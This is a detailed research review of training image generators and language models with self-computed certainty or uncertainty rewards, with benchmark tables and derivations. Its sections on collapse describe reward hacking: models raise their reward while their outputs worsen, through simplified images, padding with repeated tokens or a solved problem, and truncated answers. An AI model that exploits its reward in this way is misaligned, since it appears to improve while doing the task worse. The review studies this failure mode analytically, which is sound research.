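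Lee and colleagues then trained a model on the confidence reward. It did worse than the untrained model on every measure, and its GenEval score fell to 0.474 and its text score to 0.446. Its images were also much simpler. Their average PNG size fell from 334 to 213 KiB on GenEval prompts and from 377 to 203 KiB on text prompts.

It is harder to explain why this model failed when the released one did not. Lee and colleagues used the settings that Kim and Cho report, including the restriction to late denoising steps, a group size of 16, the same KL weight and 2,000 iterations. There are still a few differences:

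- Lee and colleagues trained on a different type of GPU.
- They drew separate noise samples for each image, whereas Kim and Cho used the same ones for all images of a prompt.
- They divided rewards by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Kim and Cho's formula uses that of each prompt's group, although their code may not.

None of these looks large enough to cause such a difference on its own. But Kim and Cho's experiments show that a modest change in settings can cause collapse, so a small difference in code or random numbers might be enough. The released model may also come from a run, or a point in a run, where the simplicity bias had not yet become dominant. Lee and colleagues may also have made an error. They ran the training with only one random seed, and they propose a competing reward, so a weak result for SOLACE makes their method look better.

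The failed run matches both the measured preference for small files and the collapse that Kim and Cho describe, so it is good evidence that the usual safeguards don't always work. The evidence that SOLACE improves images is weaker. The user study still supports it, but the automatic tests need to be repeated using the same code to score both models. Several training runs with regular measurements of file size would show whether collapse is the normal outcome or an accident.

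### Rewarding uncertainty

Chen and colleagues use Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that handles both text and images. For each prompt, the model writes a short description of the picture and then generates the picture as a sequence of image tokens, so the researchers can measure self-certainty directly.

Researchers first trained Janus-Pro on four outside rewards, which measure visual appeal, the presence of objects, their attributes and the overall match to the prompt. The model's self-certainty on image tokens fell during training. In contrast, self-certainty rose when they trained a small Qwen language model to solve mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. They concluded that image generators benefit from lower certainty, because highly certain ones produce plain, uniform pictures.

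This is only a correlation, and the two runs differ in model, task and type of reward. The direct test was to use negative self-certainty as the only reward. For each of GenEval's 553 prompts, the model wrote eight descriptions and made one image from each, and GRPO favoured the least certain results. Chen and colleagues call this method IRIS. These are the scores before training and after 800 steps, for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

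| Benchmark | 1B before | 1B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench (combining objects and attributes) | 0.334 | 0.378 | 0.385 | 0.391 |
| WISE (prompts that need world knowledge) | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| TIIF-Bench, short instructions | 0.503 | 0.566 | 0.620 | 0.626 |
| TIIF-Bench, long instructions | 0.542 | 0.568 | 0.602 | 0.633 |
| GenEval | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

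The small model improved about as much as one trained on all four outside rewards, except on GenEval, where the model trained on outside rewards reached 0.75. Fifteen people also chose the best of three images for 100 prompts. They picked the IRIS image 45 per cent of the time, the outside-reward model's image 42 per cent, and the untrained model's image 13 per cent.

The large model gained much less. Its improvements on WISE and GenEval are within the reported variation between random seeds, and outside rewards did clearly better on T2I-CompBench and WISE. Its only sizeable gain was on TIIF-Bench's long instructions. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models have less to gain because they start out better. But there may be another problem, because on WISE the large model's images became more realistic (0.547 to 0.571) and more attractive (0.553 to 0.621) while their consistency with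 the prompt fell from 0.434 to 0.421. In the small model, all three improved.

### Does this simply pay for complexity?

Lee and colleagues object that negating a confidence reward would just reward complex images. For SOLACE's score, this follows from their measurements. Reversing the score's sign changes its correlation with file size from −0.75 to 0.75. The reversed score would still be close to chance at picking the more correct image, ranking it higher in 52 per cent of GenEval pairs and 49 per cent of text pairs.

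IRIS uses a different score and a different generator, and Chen and colleagues don't report file sizes or how well self-certainty predicts correctness among images of one prompt. Still, some of their results support the objection. They tried several combinations of rewards and scored the images with the four outside reward models, which IRIS doesn't train on:

| Certainty on text tokens | Certainty on image tokens | Result |
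|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Best |
| Lower | No reward | Little change |
| No reward | Lower | Similar to the best at first, worse after 200 steps |
| Lower | Higher | Rapid decline |

Raising certainty on image tokens clearly hurts Janus-Pro, but lowering it without a reward on the text also stops working fairly soon. This would be expected if rewarding lower certainty first adds useful detail and then keeps adding more regardless of the prompt.

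Similarly, the descriptions became longer and more elaborate during training, even though the model's instructions ask for at most 50 words and forbid details that the prompt doesn't mention. For a prompt about a couch below a potted plant, the description after 800 steps calls both objects green and then calls the couch light brown. It also gives the plant a leafy texture but no visible leaves. Chen and colleagues see the richer descriptions as an improvement in reasoning, but this example is just more detailed, and partly contradictory.

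The KL penalty offers only weak protection. With a fixed reward, the best policy multiplies the old probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizes them. IRIS sets $\beta$ to 0.01, so if one output scores one standard deviation above another in its group, the best policy would multiply its relative probability by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. The calculation is rough because the reward changes during training, but it shows that the penalty would permit an almost complete shift toward uncertain outputs. For SOLACE, with $\beta = 0.04$, the factor is still $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion.

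Chen and colleagues confirmed that the KL penalty isn't enough by keeping it in place and raising negative self-certainty directly with ordinary gradient steps instead of GRPO. Within hundreds of steps, the images became meaningless. The reward is highest when the model gives every token the same probability, which produces random tokens, and following the gradient directly moves the model toward that state. GRPO works more slowly because it doesn't differentiate through the score and can only choose among images the model has produced. Using GRPO and stopping after 800 steps probably protect IRIS more than the KL penalty does.

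The benchmark results partly answer the objection. The small model got better at giving objects the right colours (its T2I-CompBench score rose from 0.49 to 0.79) and at placing them correctly (GenEval rose from 0.52 to 0.66), which would not happen if IRIS only added clutter. Its score for counting objects did not improve (0.42 before and 0.41 after). But more complexity can also improve correctness if the original pictures are so plain that they leave things out. One could separate these explanations by training Janus-Pro with file size as the reward. If the scores rose just as much, self-certainty would be adding nothing beyond complexity.

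SOLACE rewards confidence and IRIS rewards uncertainty, yet both can help for a while. Image quality tends to rise and then fall as probability density increases, so which reward helps depends on where a generator starts. Stable Diffusion's training images come from a rough 10-step sampler, and greater confidence may remove some of their faults. Janus-Pro's small version tends to make plain pictures, so it may benefit from less certainty. Chen and colleagues tried rewarding both confidence and uncertainty on Janus-Pro, but neither paper tests rewarding Stable Diffusion for inaccurate denoising, which should make its images worse from the start if this explanation is right.

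## What happens when a language model is rewarded for its own certainty?

Rewarding a language model for its own certainty often improves its answers to mathematics problems at first. If training continues, the reward usually keeps rising while the answers get worse.

### The rewards in use

In the formulas below, an answer $y$ has $T$ tokens, $p_t$ is the model's prediction at position $t$, $H$ is entropy and $U$ is the uniform distribution. The two most likely tokens at position $t$ have probabilities $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$.

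| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac1T\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)$ | Intuitor |
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac1T\sum_t H(p_t)$ | RENT, EM-RL |
| Average log-probability | $\frac1T\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | EM-RL |
| Gap between the top two tokens | $\frac1T\sum_t \left[p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right]$ | RLSF (on the final answer only) |
| Whole-sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | RLSC |

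Agarwal and colleagues proposed EM-RL, and *Confidence Is All You Need* (2025) proposed RLSC. The first four rewards are averages over tokens, while whole-sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities.

(In their appendices, Zhao and colleagues and He and colleagues both print the entropy reward with the wrong sign. That version would pay the model for being uncertain, and the collapses they report fit the correct sign.)

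### The early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Their method, Intuitor, sampled seven answers to each problem and rewarded self-certainty, with a KL weight of 0.005. A second run used the same settings but rewarded correct answers.

| Benchmark | Before | Self-certainty | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
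| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and better on the programming tests, which neither run's training included. Models from other families also improved. On MATH500, Llama 3.2 3B's score rose from 43.6 to 47.6 per cent and OLMo 2 7B's from 30.2 to 37.2 per cent.

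Some of this improvement comes from learning how to respond at all. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B began at 0.2 per cent on GSM8K because it mostly produced repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt. After one pass through the problems, or about 59 updates, it scored 71.1 per cent. It can hardly have learned school mathematics in so few updates without seeing a single answer, so it must have had most of the ability already.

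The gains in mathematics also came very early. After ten updates, Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.1 per cent on GSM8K and 61.8 per cent on MATH500, slightly above its scores at the end of training. When it was rewarded for correct answers instead, it scored only 75.8 and 59.6 per cent after ten updates, but it continued to improve.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced RENT and tested it on six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. To measure how much of the gain was only a matter of formatting, they also trained each model with a reward for putting its answer in the required format. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

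| Benchmark | Before | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC (school competition) | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

RENT clearly does more than fix the format on four of the five benchmarks, but on those four the model trained on the test questions, without their answers. Only GSM8K had separate training questions. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward for three of the six models, and only Mistral beat it by more than one percentage point. Several of the models had little room to improve on GSM8K, so this is weak evidence against RENT, but it is still unclear how well the gains carry over to new questions. AIME has only 30 questions, so the large gain there amounts to three or four more correct answers.

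Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model with random rewards. Its average over the five benchmarks was 50.2 per cent before training, 52.8 with random rewards, 55.5 with Intuitor and 57.7 with RENT. About a third of RENT's gain therefore requires no information from the reward. But when Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with random rewards, its performance dropped severely.

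### Deriving the sharpening

The simplest reward to analyse is the log-probability of an answer under the frozen reference model. The best policy for a fixed reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so with this reward it is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the power is 3. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, the cubes are 0.216 and 0.064, and rescaling gives 77 and 23 per cent. If the sharpened model then becomes the reference for a second round, the split becomes about 97 to 3. The formula does not depend on which answer is right. If the less likely answer is correct, accuracy falls from 40 to 23 per cent in the first round.

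In most experiments the model being trained also computes the reward, so the reward is $\log \pi$ and the objective becomes

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

The first expectation is highest when the policy puts all its probability on one answer, and the second is highest when that answer is the reference model's most probable one. For any $\beta$ up to 1, the best policy therefore always gives that answer. A larger penalty preserves some variety. With $\beta = 2$, for example, the 60/40 split becomes 69/31.

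Experiments typically use a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.01 or less, which allows almost complete sharpening, as it did with IRIS. Averaging the log-probability over hundreds of tokens shrinks the reward and would by itself make the penalty relatively stronger, but GRPO rescales the rewards, which cancels this effect.

### A convergence theorem for majority voting

He and colleagues prove that one kind of self-computed reward leads to a single answer. The reward is majority voting, which gives 1 to every sample whose final answer is the most common in its group and 0 to the rest. Let $p$ be the total probability of the majority answer. If an update reached the best policy for the current reward, the new probability would be

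$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability $p$ of a majority answer would rise from 40 per cent to 83, 97 and then 99.6 per cent over three updates. Real updates raise $p$ by only part of that amount. According to the theorem, $p$ still converges to 1, and once the remaining probability $1 - p$ is small, each update shrinks it by at least a constant factor.

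The conclusion that $p$ approaches 1 depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the majority answer never changes. The second, as the theorem states it, is that $p$ rises at every update, which is not enough because a rising sequence can level off below 1. The proof uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the best policy. Measurements on four mathematics problems still support the conclusion. With 1,024 samples per update, the majority answer's share rose from between 7 and 15 per cent to more than 98 per cent within 50 updates.

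He and colleagues offer only a proof sketch for the other rewards, and it excludes self-certainty. They assume that a more probable answer always earns a higher reward. This is true for the probability of a whole sequence but not for averages over tokens, so the argument doesn't cover a model that learns to pad its answers with easily predicted tokens.

### How training ends in mathematics

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. For a while, training with majority voting matched or beat training with correct answers on AIME and AMC problems. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tried five rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the group size, the KL penalty and the number of updates per batch of answers. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse. A run that combined the most stable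 settings for majority voting lasted about 1,000 updates, roughly four passes through the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | Usual outcome |
|---|---|
| Whole-sequence probability | Very short answers |
| Negative token entropy, average log-probability | Repetition |
| Self-certainty, majority voting | Gradual decline |

Rewarding a model for the probability of its whole answer favours short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. GRPO magnifies the differences. When one answer in a group of eight, usually one of the shortest, is far more probable than the others, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each.

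The entropy reward can reduce a model to pure repetition if it already tends to repeat itself. When Zhao and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model produced the same character over and over after a few updates, whatever the prompt. The stronger Qwen2.5-3B reached similar peak accuracy with the entropy and self-certainty rewards. Over the rest of the two-pass run, accuracy with the entropy reward declined steadily and answers grew longer, while accuracy with self-certainty stayed near its peak.

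Self-certainty is also an average, so padding can raise it too. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model compute the self-certainty scores. After about 100 updates, the trained model was adding an already solved problem to its answers, and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the model. (Kim and Cho found the opposite with images, where a frozen scorer prevented the worst over-optimization.)

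A changing scorer does not always prevent failure. The first attempt to train Qwen2.5-7B with Intuitor failed almost immediately. The model already tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. Training became stable only after Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more answers per problem.

### Shrinking answers in programming

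Jin and colleagues trained on 6,753 programming problems with the four averaged rewards. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model trained on a larger model's long solutions. They sampled 16 answers per problem, capped each at 8,192 tokens and used no KL penalty. For comparison, they did another run in which they rewarded programs that passed tests.

| Measure | Update 10 or earlier | Certainty rewards, update 100 | Test-based reward, update 100 |
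|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Average negative log-probability per token | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

Accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6 per cent after 30 updates with the entropy reward, and at about 15 per cent after 40 or 50 updates with the other three. Accuracy with the test-based reward reached 15.4 per cent after 100 updates. Accuracy with self-certainty had fallen to 9.3 per cent by update 200.

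Shorter answers may explain part of the early success. With an average length of 7,300 tokens and a limit of 8,192, many answers must have hit the limit, usually before completing a program. Even the test-based reward cut the average by 2,000 tokens. When Jin and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens at test time, the certainty rewards lost their advantage. After 80 updates, the two best certainty rewards scored 14.0 and 14.7 per cent, against 17.9 per cent for the test-based reward.

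They also repeated the training with a limit of 16,000 tokens and added a run with random rewards. The model scored 18.5 per cent on LiveCodeBench when trained with the test-based reward, 15.2 per cent with random rewards and 14.5 per cent with the best certainty reward. Once answers had room to finish, rewarding this model for certainty was no more useful than rewarding it at random.

### Why did averaging not prevent the shrinkage?

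He et al. and Jin et al. seem to disagree about length. He et al. suggest that dividing by length would probably reduce the drift toward short answers that they saw with whole-sequence probability. But all the rewards that Jin et al. tested were already averages, and the answers still lost about 85 to 90 per cent of their length. Zhao et al. found, as one would expect, that answers quickly became shorter with total log-probability and much too long with average log-probability, although they used a different Qwen model for each reward.

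An average rewards whatever change in length removes uncertain tokens or dilutes them, and which change works best depends on how long the answers are at the start. Suppose an answer has 7,000 tokens of reasoning with an average log-probability of −1.0 and 300 tokens of code with an average of −0.2:

| Answer | Tokens | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and code | 7,300 | −0.97 |
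| The same, plus 800 repeated tokens at −0.01 | 8,100 | −0.87 |
| A tenth of the reasoning, and code | 1,000 | −0.76 |
| Code only | 300 | −0.20 |
| Code, plus 7,800 repeated tokens at −0.01 | 8,100 | −0.02 |

When an answer is already close to the length limit, there is little room for padding, so cutting the reasoning raises the score more. Once the answer is short, padding raises the score more than further cuts would. A model whose answers are short from the beginning can start padding right away.

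If this explanation is correct, the programming answers should first shrink and later grow to the limit. The appendix of Jin and colleagues seems to show this pattern. Three of the four standard runs end at 8,000 tokens or more, between updates 150 and 170, with almost no uncertainty left. The fourth, self-certainty, stays short, at about 600 tokens after 200 updates. The paper does not explain how the same settings produce about 1,000 tokens at update 100 and 8,000 at update 150, and it describes the increase as starting from about 7,300. The two sets of numbers may come from separate runs.

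Jin and colleagues attribute the two outcomes to differences in group size, temperature and KL penalty. A simpler explanation could be that the runs stopped at different times. The runs with changed settings lasted about 100 updates or fewer where their length is reported, so those that ended with short answers may have stopped before answers started getting longer. If so, the two studies largely agree that entropy rewards end in repetition.

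The KL penalty cannot explain the difference between them, because neither used one by default. When Jin and colleagues added a penalty with a weight of 0.005, collapse slowed but did not stop. With self-certainty, answers were down to about 1,460 tokens after 80 updates. In experiments by He and colleagues, the same weight delayed the collapse of majority voting by only about 40 updates. A short run can also avoid collapse without a penalty, since Intuitor reached 59.8 per cent on MATH500 without one and 61.2 per cent with a weight of 0.005.

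Programming problems alone don't seem to cause the shrinkage either. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on them for 50 updates with self-certainty as the reward, and it began to write out its reasoning before the code. That run was short, though, and its KL weight was 0.01.

The starting model probably matters more, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B writes such long answers. But the model does not collapse under every self-computed reward. When He and colleagues trained it on mathematics with majority voting, more than 80 per cent of its rewards agreed with the correct ones throughout the run. Starting length can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's answers also shrank, and it is not a long-form reasoning model. It may have dropped its explanations and kept the more predictable code.

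Group size probably explains some of the difference in speed. Jin and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem and He and colleagues sampled 8, and both found that collapse usually happens sooner with larger groups. When self-certainty was the reward and groups had 8 or 12 answers, the programming answers were still 3,000 to 3,200 tokens long after 70 to 80 updates.

The starting length and the group size together seem the most likely explanation, but no experiment has varied the model and the task separately. Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the programming problems and the DeepSeek model on the mathematics problems, with the same averaged rewards and group size, would show whether the model or the task matters.

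### Does self-certainty last longer than the others?

He and colleagues rank self-certainty among the most stable rewards, partly because it changed their model so little. The model's scores neither collapsed nor improved much, whatever the group size. But in the main programming experiment, self-certainty came last, with a final accuracy of 9.3 per cent. The other three rewards ended between 13.3 and 13.9 per cent, even though the models trained on them gave answers that ran almost to the token limit. Those models presumably wrote a program first and then repeated themselves, which harms accuracy less than leaving out the reasoning.

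The order of the rewards changes again on Qwen3-4B, where Jin and colleagues measured 41.5 per cent on LiveCodeBench with self-certainty, 37.3 per cent with the entropy reward and 34.6 per cent with the test-based reward. The lead appeared early and lasted until the run ended after 105 updates. This is the best result for a certainty reward on programming, but there was no random-reward run for comparison. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, self-certainty and the test-based reward were nearly equal, at 26.3 and 26.5 per cent.

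These results don't support a general ranking of the two rewards. The entropy reward reached the higher peak on the DeepSeek model and in the tests of Prabhudesai and colleagues, while self-certainty lasted longer in both mathematics studies that trained for more than a few dozen updates.

### Ways to delay or avoid collapse

A small training set can prevent collapse under majority voting. He et al. ran 600 updates on sets of different sizes. Performance remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The model trained on 32 problems also moved half as far from the original, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 512. They suggest that a model trained on a small set memorizes a few answers instead of changing its general behaviour.

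A simpler possible reason is that once all eight answers to a problem agree, majority voting gives them equal rewards and the problem no longer changes the model. With 32 problems, this soon happens to nearly all of them. Certainty scores almost never tie, so they would keep changing the model.

The programming experiments suggest that small training sets give less protection with certainty rewards than with majority voting. Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench. Answer length collapsed after about 70 updates, later than on the full training set, and accuracy with the self-certainty reward fell from 16 to 10 per cent. (The paper describes this as three passes through the problems, but the 136 updates it reports would be about 31 passes at its usual batch size.) This does not directly contradict the majority-voting results, because 279 lies between the sizes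 that were safe and unsafe there. Repeating the experiment with 32 problems and a certainty reward would test the explanation based on ties.

Higher sampling temperatures also delayed collapse in mathematics for the entropy and probability rewards. They didn't help in programming, where a temperature of 1.2 often gave a slightly higher peak score but a lower final one.

Another option is to reward the model briefly for certainty and then for correct answers. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass with each reward, and it reached 67.2 per cent on MATH500, compared with 64.4 per cent after two passes with rewards for correct answers. That difference is only 14 problems out of 500, so it could be chance. Averaging the advantages from the two rewards in a single run gave 63.2 per cent, slightly below the 63.6 per cent from one pass with rewards for correct answers alone.

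In programming, the switch reduced the amount of testing but did not improve the result. Jin and colleagues trained a model with self-certainty for 50 updates, then with the test-based reward for 40 more. It reached 15.1 per cent, about the same as the 15.4 per cent from using tests throughout. Switching after 80 updates gave 12.5 per cent, and switching after 105 gave 12.0 per cent. A late switch did less harm with the entropy reward, and the model recovered to 14.8 per cent even when the switch came after 105 updates.

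He and colleagues also found that the time a model takes to collapse can help predict how much it will gain from ordinary training with correct answers. They trained seven models with majority voting and counted the updates until fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards agreed with the correct ones. The models that lasted longest tended to gain most from ordinary training. With settings that speed up collapse, all seven collapsed within 14 to 195 updates, and the whole test used less than a fifth of the tokens needed to train them all with correct answers.

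None of these measures gives the model new information about whether its answers are right. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) describes this as a general problem: the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more easily training can exploit it.

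## When does certainty point to a better answer?

Rewarding certainty improves a language model's mathematics for a while, but SOLACE's confidence score barely predicts which of several images matches the prompt. Chen and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained on outside rewards, with self-certainty rising in mathematics and falling in image generation. The reason probably lies in what makes a model more certain of one output than another for the same prompt.

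### Ranking answers to one prompt

Under GRPO, a certainty reward helps if the correct answers in a group tend to be the more certain ones. Certainty also varies with length, style and detail. If it varies more with these than with correctness, training mostly changes the wrong thing. Here are two invented groups, with the advantages that GRPO would assign:

| Output | Certainty score | Advantage |
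|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics problem* | | |
| Correct, terse | 22.3 | 1.26 |
| Correct, wordy | 21.6 | 0.58 |
| Wrong, terse | 20.5 | −0.48 |
| Wrong, wordy | 19.6 | −1.36 |
| *"Three apples on a patterned cloth"* | | |
| Three apples, detailed cloth | 0.70 | −1.17 |
| Three apples, plain cloth | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Two apples, plain cloth | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| Two apples, detailed cloth | 0.80 | −0.65 |

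In the mathematics group, correct answers score 1.9 higher on average than wrong ones, while terse answers score only 0.8 higher than longer ones, so both correct answers outscore the wrong ones. In the image group, images with a plain cloth score 0.35 higher than those with a patterned one, and correct images score 0.15 lower than wrong ones, so the highest-scoring image has too few apples and a plain cloth.

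A standard identity gives the size of these effects. Suppose sharpening multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the reward, and then rescales. The average of any property $f$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$$

If $f$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, accuracy rises as long as the covariance between $f$ and the reward is positive. But length and detail also change, each at its own rate. Lee and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.75 between SOLACE's confidence and file size. Sharpening that raises average confidence by 0.1 standard deviations would therefore lower average file size by 0.075 standard deviations, while correctness would barely change. The covariance also depends on the current model, so it can shrink or change sign during training.

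Certainty may point to better answers in mathematics because a mistake often makes the following text harder to predict. Kang and colleagues give an example in which a wrong first step lowers self-certainty in the later steps, even though the later calculations are correct. In a picture, leaving out an apple doesn't make the rest harder to predict.

Many studies compare the certainty of correct and incorrect answers across a whole benchmark, which can be misleading. For example, a model might be certain on easy questions and get 90 per cent of them right, but be uncertain on hard ones and get 10 per cent right. Suppose its certainty is unrelated to correctness among answers to the same question. If the benchmark has equally many easy and hard questions, a random correct answer still has higher certainty than a random incorrect one about 90 per cent of the time. GRPO could not use this difference,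 because it compares answers to the same question, where the figure is 50 per cent.

### Picking the most certain answer

Selection experiments avoid this problem because they choose among answers to the same question. Kang and colleagues sampled up to 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, discarded those without a readable final answer, and kept the one with the highest self-certainty. The fairest baseline is the first response with a readable answer, which is effectively a random choice. The table shows accuracy with 64 samples, or 32 for LiveBench-Math, a set of problems published after the model.

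| Benchmark | First readable answer | Most certain answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.1% | 88.9% | 91.0% |
| MATH | 49.1% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| CRUXEval-O | 42.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| LiveBench-Math | 17.7% | 22.0% | 26.3% |

Self-certainty helps identify correct answers, but less than a simple vote does. Weighting the votes by certainty rank raised the MATH score only from 63.4 to 64.1 per cent.

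Another of their results shows that self-certainty is a noisy signal. They grouped the samples by final answer and chose the answer with the highest average self-certainty. Accuracy on MATH was 46.9 per cent with 8 samples and 32.9 per cent with 64, far below a random choice. The score of an answer that appears only once depends on a single sample, while a common answer's score is averaged over several and so tends to be less extreme. With more samples there are more one-off answers with unusual scores, and the one with the highest score is chosen.

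Self-certainty did better than the alternatives in these tests. Average log-probability often gave its highest scores to responses with no final answer, many of which repeated themselves or stopped early. The other measures also favoured long responses, while self-certainty was largely unrelated to length. Kang and colleagues conclude that a model cannot raise its self-certainty with long, meaningless reasoning, but the padding in the later Intuitor run with a frozen scorer contradicts this. A score can be unrelated to length among ordinary samples and still reward padding once a model is trained to maximize it.

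The advantage is much less consistent in newer models. *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection by self-certainty on five models with 14 to 120 billion parameters and six benchmarks. Selection beat the average sample in 15 of the 30 combinations, and the mean change was only 0.2 percentage points. Results differed even between the two mathematics benchmarks, as selection helped four of the five models on AIME 2025 but hurt four on Minerva Math. It also hurt four models on tasks that require planning and tool use. With selection, GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, did worse on five of the six benchmarks.

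The position of the uncertain passages, which an average over the whole answer ignores, was more informative. When Zhao, Zhu and colleagues chose the answer whose uncertain passages came earliest, accuracy rose in all 30 combinations, by 5.3 points on average. Uncertainty at the start can reflect a choice between approaches, while uncertainty near the end more often means that the reasoning has gone wrong.

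### Choosing one step at a time

*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) applies self-certainty to single reasoning steps. The method samples 2, 4 or 8 versions of the next step, keeps the most certain one and continues from there. The paper tests it on small Qwen and Llama models with MATH500 and 100 GSM8K-style problems, in English and Danish.

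The method consistently matched or beat greedy decoding, and it often matched or beat majority voting with the same number of samples. The models did much worse in Danish, but the proportional gains were similar, and in some cases Qwen2.5-1.5B solved four times as many problems as with greedy decoding. The signal therefore probably doesn't work only on familiar English phrasing.

Some of the comparisons unfairly favor the step-wise method, though. Legrand and colleagues stopped greedy decoding at 1,500 tokens on MATH500 but allowed the step-wise method up to 40 steps of 300 tokens each. Majority voting with two samples is also a weak baseline, because two different answers tie.

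They also found that selecting too often can lower accuracy. On 100 MATH500 problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did best when they selected among 16 candidates only in the first few steps, and selecting at every step lowered accuracy. The exact turning point is uncertain with only 100 problems, but the pattern resembles the rise and fall in training. Because the model's weights never changed here, repeatedly choosing the most certain continuation is apparently enough to cause the decline.

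### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, also did not change the model's weights. They sample answers in proportion to $p(y)^\alpha$, usually with $\alpha = 4$. The sharpening formula gives the same distribution for a log-probability reward with $\beta = 1/3$.

Lowering the temperature to 1/4 sharpens each token separately, whereas power sampling sharpens whole texts. Suppose a model can write three two-token texts: "ab" with probability 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.3 each. The first token is "b" with probability 0.6. At temperature 1/4, this rises to 0.84, because "b" has weight $0.6^4 = 0.1296$ and "a" has weight $0.4^4 = 0.0256$. When whole texts are sharpened, "a" has weight $0.4^4 = 0.0256$ and "b" has weight $0.3^4 + 0.3^4 = 0.0162$, so the first token is "a" with probability 0.61. Power sampling thus favours a first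 step that leads to one very probable solution over a step that leads to many less probable ones.

Computing these probabilities exactly would require a sum over all possible texts, so Karan and Du sample with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm instead. The sampler generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to the ratio of $p^\alpha$ for the new and old versions, corrected for how likely the rewriting was to produce each one. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. For an average MATH500 answer, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

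These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column is the same model after GRPO training on MATH problems.

| Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Sharpening alone achieves most of the improvement that reinforcement learning does. Most of sharpening's gain comes from the lower temperature, which accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500. The answers became longer, increasing from an average of 600 tokens to 679. The largest reported lead over GRPO, almost 60 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is less impressive than it looks because GRPO had reduced that model's score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent.

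Karan and Du found that $\alpha = 4$ worked best on MATH500, though results changed little above 2. They warn that maximizing likelihood outright is not necessarily the best choice. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster sampler for the same distribution that matched or beat theirs in 13 of 16 tests.

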